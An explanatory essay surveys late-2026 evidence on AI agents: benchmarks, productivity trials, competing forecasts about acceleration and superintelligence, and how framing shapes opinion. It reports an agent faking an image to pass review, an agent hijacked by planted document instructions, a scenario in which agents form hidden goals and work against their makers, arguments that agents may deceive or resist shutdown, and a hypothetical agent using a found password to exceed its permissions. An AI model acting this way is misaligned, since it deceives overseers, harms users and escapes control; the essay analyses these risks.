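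GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached about 50 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, reached nearly two hours. Over this period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even six hours would be almost three doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, much faster than the previous pace, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

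The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January METR (2026) had introduced a larger set, but acknowledged that it too had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. A test that a model nearly always passes cannot locate its limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of published estimates, also warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all. The published horizons are therefore better evidence of the trend up to early 2026 than of what the best agents could do by December.

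All of these tasks test research or software engineering skills, so a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any 14-hour job. Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that a job's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on work that people have done for money. Its 240 projects come mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork and cover fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The longest took over 100 hours, and a few cost more than $10,000.

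Each project consists of a written brief, the files a freelancer would need and a professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

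At launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for later models up to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The highest score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Labor Cliff* (2026) lists it with two others from the same comparison. The last column below converts each rate into projects out of 240.

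| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is about four doublings in just over a year. That pace cannot last long, because two more doublings would exceed 100%.

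Part of the rise came from the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It ran the models in Codex or Claude Code, let them operate a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and gave them up to 24 hours per project. A separate "critic" agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The center found that this loop improved results, but did not report how much of the rise came from it.

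Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 isolates the model's effect better, since both used Claude Code with the same additions. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because its text cost more per unit, so the difference in results is good evidence that changing the model matters outside programming too.

The critic's usefulness depends on how well an AI can recognise good work, and the center tested this with an automated judge. The center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models' work, then used it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at most about a third of the work it accepted was good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not show. To catch that, a judge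 would have to open the 3D file and operate the design software, which agents do badly.

Success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, unlike in METR's tests. Current models fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playing through a video game to test it, but finish some digital art or programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. How long a job takes a person evidently does not show how many difficult steps it involves for an agent.

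Hinchcliffe also points out that a rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI will take 41.3% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to people, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions favour agents, because a large part of many jobs is finding out what the client wants. However, a human client might accept a flawed first draft after one round of corrections, and the index gives no credit for that.

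Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 barely beat Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks and did slightly worse on a few in which a judge rates finished work. He still considered the rise on the Remote Labor Index enough to show that the model could handle tasks that had been impossible before.

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks taken from jobs at the organisation, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would reject or revise every piece of work. The requirements they missed may also be the harder ones. Models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments, and Fable 5.1 put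 so much information in one chart that it was hard to read.

A month later the test included newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the employee standard. That result and the 41.3% can both be right because Epoch's staff know exactly what they want from their own charts and articles, whereas evaluators of freelance work ask what a reasonable client would accept. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes a test's scores understate progress.

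### Permissions and copies

Products that use the same model can differ in what they let users do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic. Fable is available to anyone and has safeguards that restrict help with cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for that work. A customer comparing the two products might mistakenly think that one model had more knowledge than the other.

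*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how much such restrictions can affect a score. Claude Fable 5 refused many questions on a test of graduate-level science. It scored 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, but when they let another model, Opus 4.8, answer the refused questions, the two models together scored 93%. The lower figure measures what a customer gets from Fable 5 alone, but it would badly underestimate the danger if somebody bypassed the refusals.

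Feng and colleagues separate an agent's tools and passwords from its autonomy, but these also help determine what the agent can do. A company can give an agent access to email or payments in seconds, which would expand what it can do without changing the model's score on any benchmark.

Companies can also run many copies of an agent. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a September 2026 article in Live Science, reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, together they did about 100 years of work.

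Copies help partly by dividing a job and partly by making many attempts at it. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a key idea, 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain to find it at least once. Copying doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the idea, and it helps less if every copy tries the same wrong approach. There must also be a way to identify the successful attempt. OpenAI's proof was in a form that a computer could check, so nobody had to read thousands of failed attempts. A client would find it much harder to choose among 10,000 engagement ring designs.

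The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects what the example shows about scale. Using many agents helped carry out the plan in either case, and it also helped with discovery if the agents found the central idea themselves rather than starting with someone else's.

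Anthropic used a similar approach on a different kind of task. Hinchcliffe reports that about 1,000 agents took 30 hours to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. The work required no new mathematical ideas, but it is so long that a person with one chatbot window would be unlikely to finish it. For tasks like this, the claim that an agent is "just a model in a loop" is accurate but leaves out the use of many agents, which makes the result possible.

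### Relabelled software and cancelled projects

Many products that companies sell as agents may not be agents. Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, warned in June 2025 of "agent washing", in which sellers rename existing chatbots, assistants and office automation. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Calling an older program an agent gives it no new ability. For example, a program that forwards every invoice above a certain amount to a manager still follows the same fixed rule under the new name.

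This relabelling is a good reason to distrust sales figures and surveys of how many businesses "use agents", but it is not evidence about the programs that do run a model in a loop. It could make real agents look weaker than they are, since a customer disappointed by a renamed chatbot may blame agents in general.

Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. Companies abandon many other software projects too, so without a comparison it is unclear whether 40% is unusually high.

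A project can also fail because the agent costs too much, even if it can do the work. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects with a budget of up to $150 each. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. Many runs presumably cost less than the limit, but someone would also have to be paid to identify the acceptable results. Falling prices and higher success rates both reduce the cost per acceptable result, so a project that is too expensive now might be worthwhile six months later.

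### Trials with experienced programmers

The most cited evidence against the usefulness of AI tools is a trial that METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a programming tool that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

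The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This gap seriously weakens any claim about agents that relies on customers' own estimates of how much time they save.

The trial measured people working with AI, whereas METR's time horizons measure AI working alone, so AI can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that AI's autonomous abilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. An able agent could still slow an expert down. Suppose that instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes half an hour, and that failed work is useless. An expert who could do the task alone in one hour saves time only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. A newcomer who would need four hours saves time if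 the agent succeeds more than one time in eight. The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects intimately and had high standards, so they were among the people an unreliable agent was least likely to help.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published results in February 2026 that, unlike those of the first trial, suggested AI saves time. Ten programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include a small slowdown. The tools had improved since the first trial, but the pool of volunteers had also changed. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those missing tasks, so METR thought the real benefit was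 likely larger than its estimates and began redesigning the experiment.

An exploratory METR study that month, based on records of its own staff using coding agents, suggested much larger time savings. But people choose to give agents tasks that suit agents, including some they would never have done by hand. Counting the hours those tasks would have taken by hand overstates the time saved.

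## Three views of what AI agents lead to

People who agree on how many freelance projects an agent completes can still expect very different outcomes. Some expect agents to spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity did. Others think agents are already too dangerous to run unsupervised, whatever comes later. Still others expect agents to take over AI research and build a superintelligence within a few years. Those who expect gradual change and those who expect superintelligence disagree mainly about whether agents speed up the development of better agents. In November 2026, METR published evidence on that question from inside Anthropic.

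### Agents as ordinary technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his co-writer on *AI Snake Oil*, set out the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The title covers a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. Someone who thinks agents are tools now but won't remain so could accept the description and reject the prediction.

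The prediction of slow change depends on separating several stages. Invention produces new methods such as large language models, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is a person's or company's decision to use one. Industries must then rearrange their work before the economy changes much. A company might buy a programming agent in an afternoon but take years to settle who reviews its output, who answers for its mistakes and what junior staff should learn. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for a large electric motor. The big gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades too.

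Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an agent's capability from its power to change the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. On this view, people can stay safe by limiting that power through restricted permissions, audits and automatic shutoffs, even if nobody can guarantee that a model's goals are right. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most people's jobs.

They advise policymakers to build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Against fraudulent emails written by AI, for instance, that means better email filters and bank checks rather than limits on who may own a capable model. They argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

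Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied agents directly. In early 2026 they and several colleagues reported that recent gains in agents' capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which would give businesses a good reason to adopt agents slowly. In November 2025 they had published a joint statement with some of their best-known opponents, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

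The gradual view is weakest when applied to AI companies, where the usual obstacles to adoption matter least. The same organisation invents the method, builds the agent and decides to use it. Much of the staff's work is code, which they can test in minutes. Caution about agents elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not slow these companies down. A few laboratories could therefore progress very fast even if the wider economy adopts agents slowly.

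Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even a brilliant model in a laboratory would have little power until people gave it access to the outside world. This reply assumes that laboratories can contain their models, which the breakouts of 2026 make less certain.

### Agents as a present danger

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents without relying on a forecast. They list values that people want agents to serve, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and consider what happens to each as users give up control. Some risks come from the model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a model that invents facts will do so even in a chat window, but autonomy makes this fault worse because the model may act on what it invented. For other values, more autonomy brings both benefits and harms. An agent that needs less guidance could help a blind person through a busy station,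 but it could also replace the person whose job was to do that.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that one harm can set off others. For example, a criminal could hijack an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, make it send out confidential files, and then use the files to damage the user's finances or reputation and to choose further victims. A user who trusts the agent too much may not notice until late. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

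They argue that models will keep making mistakes and remain open to manipulation, that a mistake spreads further when nobody is checking, and that the final increase in autonomy adds too little benefit to justify the danger. They prefer agents that leave people some control. Their argument does not depend on AI continuing to improve.

A serious objection is that people can be poor supervisors. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. If a tired user would catch five of the harmful ones and an automatic check would catch nine, giving up control to the check reduces harm. Mitchell and colleagues' worry about misplaced trust strengthens the objection, since a user who trusts an agent too much will approve its requests too easily.

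They could still accept the automatic check, because they oppose agents that run new code beyond set constraints, and a check is a constraint. The 1980 example suggests that the check should be independent of the agent. People found that error by comparing separate systems, and a checking model that shares the agent's training may miss the same errors the agent does.

### Agents as a stage on the way to superintelligence

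Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The newsletter Understanding AI, whose writer has taken part in one of Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises, summarises the argument as AI reaching human level, rapidly improving itself and then greatly accelerating science and economic growth. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its series of agents. The last column of the table shows how fast the company's methods for building AI improve, compared with what its staff would achieve without AI.

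| Date in *AI 2027* | Agents | Speed of research on methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Clumsy personal assistants, and programming agents that are more useful | – |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 writes code for OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 programs better than any person, in 200,000 copies | 4 times |
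| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any person | 50 times |

AI 2027 describes assistants in 2025 that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but are too unreliable for most people to use. Programming agents matter more in the scenario because OpenBrain's researchers spend much of their time on code, and each agent helps to build its successor. Even 200,000 superb programming agents only raise the pace of research to four times normal, because they must still wait for computers to run their experiments and don't always choose good ones.

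Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2, so OpenBrain's managers fear they will lose their lead if they pause at all. Training rewards the agents for success and for appearing honest, and by September Agent-4 has goals of its own. Researchers find evidence that it is working against them. The scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4 and rebuilds its systems so that people can inspect their reasoning. Humanity survives, but a small committee gains enormous power.

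Four claims hold this story together:

1. Agents will become good enough at programming and experiments to do AI research.
2. Each improvement will speed up research by enough to bring the next one sooner.
3. Training will not reliably give agents the intended goals, and tests will not reliably reveal the failure.
4. Competition will stop companies from pausing for long.

A person could accept the first two and expect a good outcome, or accept the last two and expect nothing dramatic for decades.

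El Louadi was partly criticizing this scenario when he complained that nobody had seen AI redesign itself. He wrote in November 2025 that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains over one or two rounds and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. He also presented *AI 2027* as a claim that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete, though in one of its two endings people survive and a few of them hold power. His point about evidence was fair at the time, but a year later only the part about autonomous self-improvement is still very convincing.

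Bengio wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) with a different group from the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*. They argue that the danger comes from agency itself, which they describe as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. Because of instrumental convergence, such an agent may deceive people or avoid shutdown, and better training in pursuing goals makes it better at both. They propose building "Scientist AI" instead, a system that forms theories about the world and answers questions by estimating the probability that each answer is true, but has no goals of its own. It could assist research and block an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

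Mitchell's group and Bengio's group both want to limit agents' autonomy, but for nearly opposite reasons. Mitchell's group mostly fears that agents will make mistakes, and greater accuracy would ease much of that fear. Bengio's group fears agents that are very good at achieving their goals, so greater ability increases its concern.

The main difficulty with Scientist AI is that somebody could turn it into an agent. A scaffold like the one in Codex could repeatedly query it for the command most likely to achieve a goal, and run each answer. Customers pay for finished work, so companies would have a strong reason to build that scaffold. The proposal therefore needs either rules against such scaffolds or a way to use Scientist AI as a check on agents that exist anyway.

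### Whether agents speed up the making of better agents

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of what they call a fast take-off, a sudden acceleration that would leave institutions no time to adapt, while the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on one. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from this material and did not try the unreleased models itself.

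Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the figures below come from Brinsa, and the last comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
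| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the main analysis's uncertainty. It also noted that Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included fits that explanation, but it could also mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals.

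The cause of the acceleration is harder to check than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

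Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, its analysis of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders therefore have moderately good evidence that progress sped up, but must largely trust METR about why.

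That trust in METR has some basis. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also complained that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

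In November, METR found this kind of partial speed-up. Chan and Huamani quote its view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. In June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks without finding the limit of what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 had chosen poor measures of success. Newer models may well do better, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

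### From faster models to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress may require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate how large that speed-up would need to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If growth in computing power did not speed up, better methods must account for all of the faster progress. If each source had supplied half of the earlier progress, methods would need to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. If methods had supplied two-thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

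Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power are equally important to finding better methods, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers need even more labour as they use up the easier ideas, so she suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

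In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. Cotra found the match surprisingly close, but it is weak support because METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers could believe AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her assumption about labour. Tripling the pace would take about five times the labour if labour were twice as important as computing power, but 27 times if it were half as important.

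Faster programming does not speed up research by the same amount either. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, considers the case where the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, cannot go any faster. If programming had taken half of the researcher's time, even instant programming would then only double the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

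These conversions allow a comparison between METR's finding and *AI 2027*, which measures research on methods rather than overall progress. If methods supplied half of earlier progress, METR's central estimate implies that methods were improving about three times as fast in October 2026, a pace the scenario reaches in January 2027. This roughly agrees with *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But at METR's lower figure of 1.3, methods would be improving only about 1.6 times as fast, close to the scenario's pace for early 2026. METR's estimates therefore leave open whether Anthropic was ahead of the scenario or well behind it.

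### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

An explosion requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next. If the pace of AI research doubled once and then stayed constant, advanced AI would arrive sooner, but there would be no explosion. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. The wait for each later generation then depends on how much harder it is to build than the one before.

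| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Twice as much as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much as the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the first row, any number of generations would fit into two years, though in practice something such as a chip shortage would limit the number. In the last row, progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology can therefore accept that agents speed up research and still reject an intelligence explosion, if they expect ideas to become harder to find at least as fast as AI speeds up researchers.

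METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The newest unreleased models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But the public evidence is much stronger for a higher pace than for a pace that keeps rising, and one year of data is too little to distinguish well between the rows of the table.

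Anthropic's researchers used some models the company had not released, so agents can speed up research this way without being sold. Sales matter because they pay for computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. A ban on selling agents would cut that revenue but would not stop anyone from using agents in the laboratory.

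Anthropic also has commercial reasons to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. By his account, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. *AI 2027* makes a similar claim about competition, but the rival there is China rather than other companies.

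### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress. The company must observe or expect the doubling, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

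In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

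On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

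Acting on an expected acceleration makes sense as a safety rule, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in benchmarks. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The announcement therefore shows that Anthropic's managers take rapid acceleration seriously, but adds little to METR's evidence that it has happened.

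The filing also warned that as AI did more of the company's work, parts of that work might become impossible for any group of people to understand and control. The company's policy for that situation is to record critical development activity and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could see this as an example of the work of controlling AI that they predicted people would do. For Bengio's group, using AI to monitor AI would raise the question of whether the monitoring AI was itself an agent.

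### How the forecasts have done

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) were too cautious by the widest margin. AI experts were also too cautious, but less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd put it at $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but he too underestimated how fast AI would improve at hard mathematics.

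These results favour people who expected rapid progress, but they barely test the main claim of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that AI would do badly on tests, and in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team they said they expected models to master most existing benchmarks soon. The revenue figure counts more against their view, because it shows that customers are buying AI faster than careful forecasters expected. Even so, $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy, and spending on a product does not show that it has changed how people work.

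The next forecasts also won't necessarily be too low just because past ones were too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who takes the risk of rapid self-improvement seriously, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His forecast looks clearly too low compared with METR's central estimate of two, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, so Greenblatt may turn out to have been nearly right.

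The table covers some of the predictions that best distinguish the views.

| Prediction | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents would be clumsy assistants in mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | Held |
| AI would noticeably speed up AI research in 2026 | *AI 2027* | Probably held at Anthropic; size uncertain |
| Agents would surpass all human AI researchers by September 2027 | *AI 2027* | Not yet due |
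| Agents would form hidden goals and work against their makers | *AI 2027* | Untested at the level of ability it describes |
| AI would take decades to transform the economy | Narayanan and Kapoor | Too early to test |
| People would stay in control of AI development | Narayanan and Kapoor | Held for the most important training work, according to METR |
| There would be no fast take-off | Narayanan and Kapoor | Not refuted, but less secure than in 2025 |
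| Risk rises as users give up control | Mitchell and colleagues | Consistent with the incidents of 2026, but nobody has measured it well |

Testing Mitchell and colleagues' claim would require records of how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy on the same kinds of task. Comparing incidents alone would mislead, because companies tend to give the most freedom to their most capable agents and may give them the hardest work. Developers have suitable records, and those that recently stopped asking users to approve each action have especially useful ones, because they could compare how often agents caused harm before and after the change.

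The dispute over take-off may be settled sooner. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, Todd estimates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year, only a few months later than in the *AI 2027* scenario. If people are still choosing most of the experiments in 2028, the scenario's timetable will have been wrong, but its account of what agents eventually lead to could still be right.

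## How wording moves opinion and whose interests it serves

Most people are more likely to hear an AI agent described as a tool, a new colleague or the precursor to a superintelligence than to follow the dispute over take-off through METR's estimates. Each description favours a different response.

In 1993 Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, argued that the way an issue is described, or framed, can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do all four, though many do only one or two.

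### One agent in three descriptions

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program. The agent lacks permission to change a file, finds a password that an employee left in another folder, and uses it to finish the repair. People who agree on these facts can still describe them very differently.

| | A tool | A colleague | An early form of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A product exceeded its permissions | An assistant overstepped its authority | A system got round a restriction to reach its goal |
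| Cause | Poor design, or a password left in the open | Vague instructions or bad judgement | Training that rewards finishing the task |
| Moral judgement | The seller or the customer was careless | The agent should have asked, and its manager should have been watching | Developers are reckless to build stronger versions |
| Remedy | Fix the software, move the password, compensate anyone harmed | Give clearer instructions and allow more freedom as trust grows | Slow or stop training until developers can control the result |

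A customer who thinks of the agent as a faulty tool will ask for an update or a refund, and probably won't ask a legislature to limit training. Someone who sees the agent as an early superintelligence may find a refund irrelevant. Calling the agent a colleague makes months of good conduct seem like a reason to grant it more access. That is sensible with people, whose characters change slowly, but a software company can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and the agent would then have a good record earned by the previous model.

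An accurate description can still lead to a bad decision. If training has made the agent likely to bypass restrictions, moving one password won't change that. Halting the training of new models would be an overreaction if the only fault was a missing instruction. The company could move the password today and investigate the training next week, but people who have heard only one description are less likely to think of doing both.

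### Human words for machines

Descriptions of an agent as a colleague or an early superintelligence usually include words such as "wanted" and "decided". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that these words cause most of the fear, because people are frightened by machines that want something rather than machines that know a lot.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Petersen and Almor found that people divided responsibility for harm between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system was described as an agent or an instrument. A program cannot pay damages, so any blame that shifts from the company to the program may leave the victim without compensation.

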